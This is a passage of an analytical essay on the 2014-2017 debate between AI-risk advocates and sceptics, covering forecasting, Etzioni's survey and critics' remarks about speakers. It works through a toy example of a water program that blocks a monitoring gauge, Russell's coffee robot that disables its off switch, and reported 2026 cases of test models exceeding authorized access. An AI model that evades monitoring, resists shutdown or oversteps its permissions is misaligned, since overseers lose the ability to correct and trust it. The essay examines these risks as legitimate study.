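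Brooks has a partial defence that Ng did not use. The old predictions were repeatedly too early, so a sensible forecaster might expect the next one to be too early as well. Bostrom had already drawn this lesson, joking that the expected date had been receding by one year per year. He suggested that forecasters favour 20 years because it is near enough to get attention and about as long as the rest of their careers. The record therefore supports later dates than the enthusiasts gave, but it can't support a confident estimate of centuries, because nobody has experience with predictions that far ahead.

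Brooks's later practice was better. In January 2018 he attached dates to his predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has reviewed them publicly each January since (for example, Brooks (2024), *Predictions Scorecard, 2024 January 01*). He also came to quote the forecaster Roy Amara's adage that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run, given in full in Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The second half of that adage is in some tension with telling people not to think about the long run.

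Stuart Russell thought the uncertainty was enough to justify concern. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he said that nobody needed a proof of disaster, only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". That threshold is too low to settle anything by itself, since it might admit every imaginable catastrophe, including the runaway nanomachines and exotic particles Russell mentioned in the same passage. His better argument, like his comparison with the bus driver, was about what the field was trying to do, and he said it was spending billions of dollars a year on that effort. A researcher who is 90 percent sure that human-level AI is more than a century off still leaves a 10 percent chance that it comes sooner, which is a large chance to ignore when human-level AI is the field's goal.

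### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's favourite reply to the claim that dangerous AI was centuries away came from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, gave an address in Leicester. According to Today in Science History, he said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, thought of the neutron chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off more than one other. Russell used the story in 2014 to argue against Brooks by name, and said that the time between an expert's "impossible" and the breakthrough may be hours rather than centuries. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, told it again in 2016 in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

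The story is true, but it is weaker evidence than Russell's wording suggests. Ord (2022) explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that no known reaction would behave as Szilard imagined until Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei could split. Building a bomb then took an industrial programme that employed, at its peak, a thousandth of the American population. The first bomb came about twelve years after Szilard's idea, which is far shorter than "centuries" but much longer than a day.

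Ng, Brooks and Bengio all argued that the field needed some new idea before it could reach human-level AI. They were probably right, but a field can need a new idea and still be quite close to its goal, as physics was in the 1930s. Ord's history includes an example of this that damages the timing objection more than the famous 24 hours. Enrico Fermi's team had been splitting uranium in the laboratory since 1934 but thought they were making new, heavier elements. For four years, the world's best physicists and chemists did not recognise fission in the results of ordinary experiments. Once the news came out in January 1939, three more scientists independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week.

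Rutherford may also be a poor example of a mistaken expert. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) explains that he was talking about bombarding atoms with protons from a new accelerator, a method that was a hopeless source of power. Bengio's answer about self-improvement was likewise correct about the method in use but did not apply to later methods.

The historian John Jenkin goes further and argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release atomic energy but played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon for as long as possible. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes him as afraid that people might unleash the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, an eminent scientist's public reassurance may not reflect what the scientist believes, though nobody has shown that any of the AI critics was hiding a similar fear.

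Russell also chose his example with hindsight, and Brooks could reply that landing an aircraft on a branch took a century. Each example shows that a delay of that length is possible, but neither indicates which one AI would resemble.

### Could anyone do useful work yet?

A distant or unknown date for dangerous AI matters to a researcher mainly because it seems to make working on the problem now pointless. The blogger Scott Alexander defended MIRI's work in a 2015 post. The opening premises that *SSC Discussion* copies from the post give no date, and neither do Bostrom's five steps. Alexander and MIRI also needed a reason to think that early work would still be useful when dangerous AI arrived.

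Rodney Brooks thought dangerous AI was too far off to work on, and called worrying about evil AI "an immense waste of time". Andrew Ng said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were less dismissive, and wanted people to think and talk about it.

MIRI's main answer was that safety usually lags behind capability, so it needs a head start. Bensinger quoted the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who said the lag occurs because nobody finds it interesting to secure a new capability until somebody has shown that it is possible. A sceptic could agree and still reject the head start, on the grounds that people can't secure a machine whose design nobody knows. Bensinger's examples of successful early work included codes designed to resist quantum computers, which cryptographers began to develop before anyone had a quantum computer large enough to break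 the old ones. But those cryptographers, unlike AI researchers, already knew from theory what the machine could calculate, so they could check a new code against it on paper.

Szilard is another test case, because he saw the danger of nuclear weapons years ahead and tried to do something about it. MIRI commissioned Katja Grace to find out how much he achieved, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her 72-page study. She found that his predictions were very good: he foresaw the chain reaction, bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and their possible role in a war with Germany. In 1934 he took out a secret patent on the chain reaction, either to keep the idea quiet or to alert the military to it, but the patent did neither.

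Szilard later persuaded a number of physicists to withhold sensitive results. This lasted until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France insisted on publishing, after which several countries started weapons programmes. In 1939 Szilard and Einstein arranged a letter to President Roosevelt that led to a committee, but Grace did not think the committee caused the American project to speed up later. Szilard probably slowed the Germans a little, but they were losing the race for other reasons.

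MIRI had an interest in finding that early warnings help, so this modest verdict deserves some trust, although MIRI notes that nobody had independently checked the conclusions. The verdict supports neither side completely, since Szilard's case shows that one person can foresee a technology long before it exists, but also that six years of foresight may change little. Szilard was trying to keep other people from building a technology, whereas MIRI wanted to find out how to build one safely.

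Some safety advocates later conceded part of the objection. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* says that the work would obviously not be important if AI were 500 years away and another transformative technology, such as nanotechnology, were only 20 years away. MIRI's comparison of AI in 200 years with safe AI in 250 does not answer this, because it leaves out what else might happen in the meantime. People also continued to claim that safety work is nearly useless until just before dangerous AI exists, and AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the reasons people give for not delaying the technology.

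The two sides were also used to thinking on different timescales. Bostrom's institute studied dangers on a scale of centuries, so, as Bensinger pointed out, learning that AI was 50 years away would have given Bostrom no reason to drop the subject. Machine learning researchers choose problems on which they can make progress in the next few years, so the timing objection was a reasonable argument for not doing the work themselves. But Brooks used it to argue that nobody should do the work, which required better evidence about dates than he or anyone else had.

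### Etzioni's survey

In 2016 Oren Etzioni tried to settle part of the argument with a survey, which AI Impacts describes in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. That March the AAAI, the main American professional society for AI, sent his anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, who are people with significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Its single question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows, or 41 percent, replied. The numbers of Fellows in the table are calculated from the percentages.

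| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had not asked the experts about the threat. He had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, then called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treated it as no threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years" while warning publicly about the risk. Bostrom, who thought the respondents to his own survey were too confident of early dates, might well have given the same answer.

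Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm from human-level AI. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that its effect would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell also asked whether people should ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

They were right on their central point, that Etzioni's result can't show how many Fellows were worried. His most popular answer, "more than 25 years", covers any later date short of never, so it doesn't distinguish a prediction of decades, like LeCun's, from one of centuries, like Brooks's. Since the question asked for a single answer without probabilities, a Fellow who saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2041 would still have ticked that answer. Their climate comparison is weaker, because scientists could already measure the warming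 and knew how to reduce it. They also overstated the Fellows' answers when they said that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence "inevitable". The result does give scepticism some support, because a quarter of the respondents answered "never", which is a stronger objection than any that Ng, LeCun, Brooks or Bengio made.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting a Fellow's insult to Bostrom and agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his article as providing data on a subject that needed it, but did not explain how a question about dates could measure fear.

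The Fellows agreed unanimously only that superintelligence would not come within ten years, and that period ended in March 2026 without it. By the start of that year, people were arguing about dates much nearer than centuries away. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and remarked that opinion had been quite different only months before. Brooks was still reviewing his forecasts, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) included a heading for what had surprised him. *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026) quoted him as saying that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog is much harder to make than most people imagine.

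## Which remarks said powerful AI would not turn against people?

Etzioni asked only about dates in his 2016 survey, but in December 2014 he had also argued that a machine could be very intelligent without having a will of its own. LeCun said much the same in 2016, and added that engineers would build powerful machines safely and could destroy one that went wrong. If these mechanism objections are right, Bostrom's argument fails no matter how soon human-level AI arrives.

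### Machines without a will of their own

Etzioni published his essay about a week after Hawking's BBC interview. He traced the popular fear of AI to one mistake, equating intelligence with autonomy. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, he wrote that people assume a smart computer will create its own goals, have its own will, and use its speed and its databases to beat humans at their own game. He believed that intelligence and free will were entirely different. According to UW CSE's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a summary from his university's computer science department, he said that fearing AI will start doing what it wants is like thinking that "a calculator will start making its own calculations".

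Oren Etzioni argued in 2014 that people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy. He thought the confusion came from their fear of becoming irrelevant, and warned that constraining AI because of such fears could prevent advances that would save lives. In 2016 he again said that pessimists overlooked AI's benefits. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell compared this to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

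Part of the essay was about timing. Etzioni pointed out that current programs could not read elementary school textbooks or pass fourth-grade science tests. *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, a LessWrong post that linked to the essay, reduced it to the claim that AGI was not coming soon. But the calculator comparison does not depend on timing, because it would apply to a machine of any ability. The same post mentions that in 1994 Etzioni had co-written what became one of the most widely read mainstream AI papers on long-term safety, so he already knew the subject.

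LeCun had already separated intelligence from autonomy in his answers to Popular Science in January 2015, and he gave his reasons in a Quora question session in July 2016. City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* quotes him as saying that people misjudge AI because the only intelligence they have encountered is that of other humans. "The will to dominate is a very human one," he wrote, and only some humans have it. He said machines would be violent or jealous only if their builders explicitly made them so.

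LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador later gave the argument an evolutionary basis in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that animals evolved a survival instinct, which leads to the impulse to dominate others, whereas AI never needed to evolve. They wrote that intelligence alone does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do".

Despite the tone of the dispute, Etzioni and LeCun partly agreed with Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. They concluded that a machine without ambitions of its own would be harmless unless somebody deliberately made it dangerous, whereas Bostrom concluded that even such a machine would be dangerous without deliberate work to make it safe.

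### LeCun's car without brakes

LeCun's other argument was that a robot takeover in the style of the *Terminator* films would take "many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design", together with no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off and no brakes or seat belts. He made the argument in a February 2016 Facebook post, which Muehlhauser reproduces, with a joking label that said he was "not being really serious".

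He thought an AGI would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable" to take over the world. For people who were still worried, he suggested that if somebody did build one, others could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. Machines already beat people at narrow tasks, and a $30 toy could win at chess. Given the same computing resources, he argued, the narrow AI would win because it could use all its resources for that goal, while the AGI also had to use some of its own to take over the world.

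Muehlhauser assumed that the joking label covered this proposal and did not reply to it. But LeCun made the proposal again on Quora that July, apparently seriously, noting that a tiger, a shark or a virus can kill a more intelligent human. In the same session he said that an existential threat from AI was not impossible, but that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He thought that people clever enough to build superhuman machines would probably not give them unlimited power to destroy humanity, and he disagreed with those who had said that preventing a disaster would take great cleverness.

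He also expected society to help. In an Axios interview quoted in The Mary Sue's *Facebook Head of AI Trusts Society as a Failsafe Against Evil*, he said that most companies simply maximize profits, working for neither good nor evil, and that rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire.

### The argument these objections had to meet

On 14 November 2014, a few weeks before Etzioni's essay, Stuart Russell argued on Edge.org that AI could be dangerous without being malevolent. He granted that people had made many unconvincing arguments about the danger, including some about machines that spontaneously become conscious and evil. His own concern was machines that are very good at making decisions, where a good decision is one that scores well on an objective written by the designer.

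The central passage of Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) describes a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to King Midas and the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

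Suppose a program divides 100 units of water a day between a town's farms and its river, and its designers score it only on the farms' share, which is one of the two variables. Each unit left in the river lowers the score by one, so the highest-scoring plan gives the farms all 100 units and the river none. This requires no hostility toward the river, because the river does not appear in the score.

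The designers could notice the dry riverbed and add a rule that the river must keep 30 units, which leaves 70 for the farms. But if the program also controls the town's wells, it can raise its score by pumping them dry, because nobody wrote a rule about groundwater.

Now suppose the town has no such rules and relies on a manager, who watches a gauge in the river and can shut the program down. The manager is satisfied as long as the river has 30 units. Over a ten-day season the program has three plans to choose from:

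| Plan | Expected water for the farms |
|---|---|
| Leave 30 units in the river every day | 10 × 70 = 700 |
| Drain the river openly, with a 50 percent chance that the manager ends the program after the first day | 100 + ½ × 900 = 550 |
| Drain the river and block the gauge, so that the manager does not find out | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

A program that can only open and close valves will leave the river its 30 units, and the town may conclude that it is safe. A program that can also block the gauge and work out the consequences of doing so will block it. Both programs have the same score and neither has any malice, so they behave differently only because of what they are able to do. This is also why Bostrom did not trust good behaviour in a weak system.

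Russell wrote "often" because the extreme result occurs only when the scored quantity and the neglected one draw on the same limited supply, and more of the scored one is always better. If the farms could use only 60 units, the program would gain nothing by taking the other 40. The example also shows only which plan scores best, not how likely anyone is to build a program that can find and carry out the third plan.

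Russell's essay also made the point that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Russell's best-known illustration of it is a robot sent to fetch coffee. After LeCun told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger or self-preservation, Russell told Vanity Fair that this was "simply and mathematically false", because a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

In 2019 LeCun and Russell argued about this on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human will switch it off.

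Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan outside the toy model, because people would retaliate. That is a fair point, and retaliation is why the second plan in the table does worst. He added that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anybody, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

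### Which objections answer Russell

Replying to LeCun on 13 February 2016, Muehlhauser agreed with his timeline of decades, as he and Bostrom always had, but objected that LeCun wrote as though people feared a malevolent AGI. Muehlhauser knew of nobody who did. The concern in *Superintelligence* was goals that are useful to almost any agent and harm people incidentally, and he quoted Russell's passage about unconstrained variables to explain it.

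He overstated this a little. Musk had talked about summoning a demon, and at least one paper from those years was about AI that people deliberately make malevolent. But he was right about the book LeCun's readers would have had in mind, and right that LeCun's post did not address Russell's argument about objectives.

The claim that the will to dominate is a human trait answers the fear in the *Terminator* films and in Musk's talk of a demon, but not Russell's argument, because the program that blocks the gauge has no wish to dominate anyone. The same is true of Ng's remark that the field was not on a path to sentience and Brooks's assurance that machines would not be intentionally evil.

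Etzioni's comparison to a calculator fails for a related reason. A calculator has one way of reaching an answer and cannot affect anything else, whereas the water program chooses among many plans, most of which its designers have never looked at. The program drains the river even though, as Etzioni said, it creates no goals of its own.

Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy would be more useful as advice to builders, but he presented it as a fact about intelligence. If the program only recommended a plan and left the valves to people, somebody would probably see the zero beside the river and refuse. That would be a real safeguard, at least until people stopped checking the recommendations or a company found it cheaper to let the program act on its own. GeekWire later described Etzioni as still arguing against the "evil AI" of science fiction.

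LeCun's evolutionary argument comes closer to Russell's version. In the 2019 exchange he accepted that goals such as self-preservation might arise as means to other ends, but thought they would drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives. He asked why, if that were wrong, non-social animals such as orangutans show no urge to dominate. The question is reasonable, but an orangutan's behaviour is weak evidence about a machine that compares plans by calculating their results. In the table, the score is the only built-in objective, and the plan that blocks the gauge comes out 300 units ahead.

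### Would engineers build in safety?

LeCun's claim about engineering does answer Russell, because LeCun accepts that a badly chosen objective could be dangerous but denies that competent people would use one. When Bengio asked him in 2019 about the coffee robot, he said he understood the argument, but it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". By then a leading AI researcher had put the case to him without talk of demons, so wording does not explain his remaining disagreement.

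He thought people could switch the robot off once it had delivered the coffee, include safety terms in its objective from the start, and keep a way to add new ones when it did something nobody foresaw. He expected this to be much easier than controlling people or companies, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, while parents and governments have to use teaching and punishment.

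Most of this is sensible, and much of it describes how engineers already work. LeCun also admitted there would be mistakes, as there had been with early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars without seat belts. Those industries became much safer, mainly by learning from accidents, so someone who expects AI to develop the same way has good reason not to expect a catastrophe.

The argument depends on people surviving each mistake and being able to correct it. In the water example, the designers can add a rule about groundwater after the first dry well, but not after the program has learned to hide the wells from them. Russell worried that a highly capable machine with access to the internet and most of the world's infrastructure could do something irreversible, in which case nobody would get to learn from the accident. Switching off a machine when it finishes its job, as with the coffee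 robot, doesn't help if it has already done the damage, or if the job never ends, like managing a town's water.

LeCun and Russell drew different lessons from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun offered it as an example of successful correction, since it had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said the case proved his point, because capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, although LeCun thought one would have to be extremely stupid to do that with a powerful machine. Both readings are fair, since the company chose a bad objective and then changed it. It could do so because the software had no means of preventing the change.

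Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the exchange, asked why anybody would build machines that were not aligned with human values, while agreeing that alignment was still a research challenge. Russell answered that people build such machines all the time, because the standard textbook method assumes a fixed and known objective. The comparison with cars is weakest here, because carmakers know what a brake is and how to test one, but nobody in 2016 knew how to write an objective that left out nothing important, or how to make sure that a machine much more capable than its operators would let them change it. LeCun's prediction depended on somebody doing that research first.

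The least convincing of LeCun's safeguards is a narrow AI built to defend against a dangerous one. It would need about the same computing resources as its opponent, an objective that correctly identified what to destroy, and somebody who noticed the danger in time to build it. Bengio, summarizing the debate, thought Russell's worry was that such a defender might also have the wrong objective, and would already be armed. LeCun pointed out that a virus can kill a person, but people have also wiped out smallpox, so the more specialized side does not always win.

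CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had gone beyond their authorized scope and gained access to outside organizations' systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". This is consistent with his view in 2016, and none of the incidents came near to a takeover. But a machine that breaks into another company while doing what people asked is very much what Russell meant by the genie, and a leading laboratory built the badly designed test environments.

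There is also some evidence that OpenAI staff anticipated the problem. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cites a New York Times report that two employees had told executives they were worried about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time. LeCun assumed that people would add the safeguards they knew how to add, but by this account the release schedule was the obstacle.

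In 2019, when Bengio suggested that future systems might foil attempts to set their objectives, LeCun first proposed using equally powerful AI to set them. He then said that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for such systems, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". This turns the engineering objection back into a timing objection, since engineers can't build safeguards for a system that nobody has designed. Bengio guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human existence was at stake. Bengio agreed with LeCun that the problem was probably solvable and that the *Terminator* was the wrong picture of it, but he thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

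## Which remarks objected to the speakers, the venue or the tone?

Some of the remarks from 2014 to 2017 objected to the people giving the warnings. Critics complained that the famous people warning about AI did not work in the field or that they were spreading fear, and one compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Brooks, LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni all made complaints of this sort, usually alongside a reason for thinking the warnings were wrong.

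### People who do not work in AI

Brooks began his November 2014 essay, which Robohub reposted, by complaining about "high profile people who are in tech but not AI" who were speculating about malevolent machines. The description fits Musk, who had compared developing AI to summoning a demon in a talk at MIT a few weeks earlier. Brooks then discussed Roombas, cats and aircraft. His argument that dangerous AI was centuries away would be just as strong without the complaint.

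Brooks made the point more forcefully in July 2017, just after Musk called AI the biggest risk facing civilization and asked for regulation before it was too late. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports that two days after Musk's remarks, Brooks told an audience at MIT they should talk about regulating the self-driving system in Musk's Teslas. The blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) reproduces part of an interview he gave TechCrunch the same week. Asked whether he agreed with Musk, Brooks named Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees as people who had called AI an existential threat, and said that what they had in common was that "they don't work in AI themselves". He added that people who did work in AI knew how hard it was to get anything to work well enough to sell.

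Brooks's remark about outsiders is only a complaint about credentials on its own, but he went on to explain why he thought they got it wrong. They had watched AlphaGo beat the Korean and Chinese champions, he said, and assumed it could do almost anything, as they would have assumed of a person that clever. He was repeating his argument about performance and competence, which is probably true of many people who watched those matches. The interviewer objected that Musk was worried about how smart AI would become, not how smart it already was. Brooks replied that a regulation has no purpose unless it changes what somebody does now, and asked which behaviour Musk wanted to change. That was a fair question, though someone without a career in robotics could also have asked it.

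LeCun also commented on his questioners' credentials, in his answers to Popular Science in January 2015. Some people had asked him what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, LeCun said that most of them were "not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists". He could have answered the question with Bostrom's own argument that an agent has reason to keep its goals intact, which implies that a machine with good goals has reason to keep them. Elsewhere in the same answers, LeCun did give an argument, which distinguished intelligence from autonomy.

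### What reporters added

Writers who were not AI researchers objected to the speakers' credentials more often and more bluntly than the researchers did. In his online article for Popular Science, Sofge contrasted the worriers with "genuine A.I. researchers" and wrote that only a science fiction writer or someone who isn't a computer scientist could imagine human-level intelligence suddenly solving itself. In his print article for the magazine, he suggested that even Musk and Hawking might not have a solid understanding of the research. Fusion, in the headline of its interview with Ng (now hosted by Splinter), called him "a guy actually working on artificial intelligence", but Ng's quoted objections were all to the argument itself.

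Ramez Naam, a technologist who had worked at Microsoft, wrote the Marginal Revolution post. He said of Musk, Hawking and Gates that "None of them are AI researchers", then disclosed that he wasn't one either, though he had managed some. He also argued that nobody would want to buy a self-driving car with opinions about where to go. Martin Ford made the same point about expertise in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), where he described the prominent figures who had spoken about AI as people "none of whom are actual AI experts".

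The law professor Ryan Calo argued in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) that nothing in the research literature pointed towards a machine with even the full intelligence of a lower mammal. Some people said this explained why predictions of an AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who "lack work experience in the field". The wording was harsher in an earlier draft, quoted in Slashdot's *Why AI Won't Take Over the Earth*, which described them as people who "possess no formal training in the field".

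Calo's footnotes cite Brooks's TechCrunch interview for the claim about work experience and Sofge's print article for the claim about lower mammals. He was thus relying partly on a reporter's handful of interviews in 2015 as evidence of what the field believed. As a lawyer, Calo could not have met his own standard, but he needed some way to weigh a technical dispute and reported what he took to be the experts' view.

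Calo also found it unlikely that one system could be so primitive as to pursue a single goal like making paperclips and so advanced as to outwit all of humanity. Bostrom had argued in his orthogonality thesis that this combination is possible, and Calo did not say where that argument goes wrong. His stronger argument was that attention is limited, and that policymakers who focused on a remote catastrophe would neglect the harms AI was already doing. He allowed that a remote chance of disaster might still deserve some attention, and mentioned that he had been to several events where established computer scientists held some version of the worry.

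The blogger Scott Alexander had already complained that critics kept changing whose opinion counted. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, his reply to Naam, he recalled being told around 2007 to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. Once Gates, Hawking and Musk believed in it, people told him that no real experts did. So he listed ten living researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its risks. They included Russell, DeepMind's Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. He added Alan Turing and I. J. Good from an earlier generation.

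The list is evidence against the claim that only outsiders took the subject seriously. It is weaker evidence that the people on it shared Bostrom's fear, since one of the ten, the roboticist Hans Moravec, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

### Fear-mongering, demons and the Terminator

Near the end of his 2014 essay, Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering". Motherboard praised the essay as an excellent case against fear-mongering, but also objected to Brooks himself. Its writer pointed out that his company's robot, Baxter, existed to put people out of work, and thought both Brooks and Musk were avoiding the subject of the harms AI was about to cause.

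In the print article for Popular Science, Bengio said that people in his field did worry about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it might put off investors and students, and that some "crazy people" who believed the claims might target researchers like him. These are good reasons to want calmer warnings, but they would apply equally if the warnings were true. Investors, at least, did not seem to be leaving, since the same article counted as many as 170 startups working on AI that January.

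Etzioni was angrier, mainly at Musk. Some time after his 2016 survey, he told Carmichael, in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, that Musk was "irresponsible, disingenuous". He objected that Musk invested heavily in AI while attacking it with "literally religious imagery", and said it was irresponsible for somebody building self-driving cars to talk of unleashing a demon. He said he had never heard anybody say anything good about Musk.

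In the same interview he said he admired Bostrom's work, though he respectfully disagreed with many of Bostrom's conclusions. He thought malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, and that Bostrom was building a serious research centre. He was reacting to two people who gave broadly the same warning, but he was angry only at the one who talked about demons.

Etzioni still disagreed about timing, however, and said the danger was not urgent or in any way imminent. He had limited evidence for this. He had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass part of an eighth-grade science test, and all of the more than 8,000 entrants failed. He may also have had a reason to speak kindly of Bostrom, because his own article on the survey had printed an insult to Bostrom.

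Bostrom partly agreed about the alarm. He told Carmichael that somebody had to draw attention to the issue so that it would attract money and talent, but that further alarm was "counterproductive" because it might alienate the researchers who would one day have to implement the safety techniques. He also defended Musk, who had funded useful research when most people in the debate only talked. Bostrom used alarming language himself, and BioEdge quotes him comparing humanity, faced with an intelligence explosion, to "small children playing with a bomb".

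Some supporters of the AI risk arguments also criticised how their own side presented them. A commenter on the LessWrong thread about Etzioni's 2014 essay wrote that if the same objection kept coming up, "we're not communicating very well". The commenter thought that telling paperclip stories, instead of deriving autonomy formally from general intelligence, had made it easy for Etzioni to reject the conclusion. The commenter was partly complaining about style, but also admitting that nobody had supplied the derivation, which is a gap in the argument.

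Researchers repeatedly brought up films. Brooks listed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot* as earlier versions of the same fear. Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, told Popular Science that researchers had a duty to teach the public "the difference between Hollywood and reality". According to The New Yorker, Etzioni called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". In an October 2017 interview with The Verge, LeCun asked that news articles about AI stop using pictures of the Terminator. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* reports that he complained of "complete misrepresentation" in the press without naming examples.

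LeCun addressed his request to editors, and Bostrom, who had himself complained about films, could have agreed with it. When a danger resembles a film, it is fair to ask where someone's fear of it came from, but the resemblance is not evidence against the danger.

The closest thing to a complaint about venue was also aimed at the press. When journalists covered the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI safety in January 2015, a writer for Popular Science accused them of misreading it on purpose and asked who would protect mankind from its "willfully ignorant journalists" (malachiorion, 2015, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*). None of the researchers quoted here complained that Bostrom had made his argument in a book for general readers instead of a technical journal.

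### The Trump comparison

The harshest remark about a person came from an unnamed AAAI Fellow who, in a comment submitted with Etzioni's survey of the Fellows, called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump, BioEdge reports. Etzioni published the remark in September 2016, when Trump was running for president.

The word "professional" hints at an argument about Bostrom's motives, since his institute existed to study catastrophes and he was paid to look for them. That argument would count equally against anyone who studies earthquakes for a living. The comparison with Trump makes no claim about AI. The comment came from one of 80 respondents, and it became public only because Etzioni chose to quote it.

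Allan Dafoe and Russell called the article an "ad hominem attack against Bostrom under the pretext of disputing his survey results". Dafoe was defending a colleague, since Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute described him as a research associate. The charge is a little too strong, because most of their reply concerns Etzioni's question about dates, which provided real evidence even though it was badly designed. They were right that readers of the article would see Bostrom insulted without learning the reasoning in his book.

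On 2 November Etzioni wrote that he should not have quoted the Fellow and had not meant to endorse the comparison. He had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. Bostrom's institute called the response constructive. This settled the dispute about manners after six weeks, but the disagreement about superintelligence had not changed since September. Etzioni added that he still differed with Dafoe and Russell on many details of the arguments, and that time would tell.

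### Did anyone say this about Russell?

The complaint about credentials could not have applied to Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley. He co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which 1,200 universities used, according to Slate Star Codex. He and Hawking had warned about AI in the same 2014 article, and he had answered Brooks by name within days of Brooks's essay.

Brooks said in 2017 that what the worriers had in common was that they did not work in AI, and he named Hawking and Rees. Russell, who did work in AI, would have been a counterexample. LeCun was more careful, writing that "most" of the people who asked about safeguards were not researchers. Calo linked such worries to a lack of experience, but his footnote on King Midas credits the analogy to Russell and counts him among a "handful" of AI experts who had joined Musk in worrying aloud. Calo does not explain why these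 experts worried despite their experience.

Etzioni seems never to have objected to anyone's credentials. He counted Russell's survey answer like any other Fellow's and addressed him as a professor when replying to him. In the remarks collected here, Ng and Bengio did not object to credentials either. The researchers who did made no such complaint about Russell, and when LeCun argued with Russell directly, he argued about engineering.

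The complaint about tone could also have applied to Russell, who liked to compare AI with nuclear weapons and wrote of "species-ending problems", but none of the critics quoted here called him a fear-monger. This may be because he was a colleague, or because his warnings included a technical account of what would go wrong. The remarks don't show which.

### When it makes sense to judge the speaker

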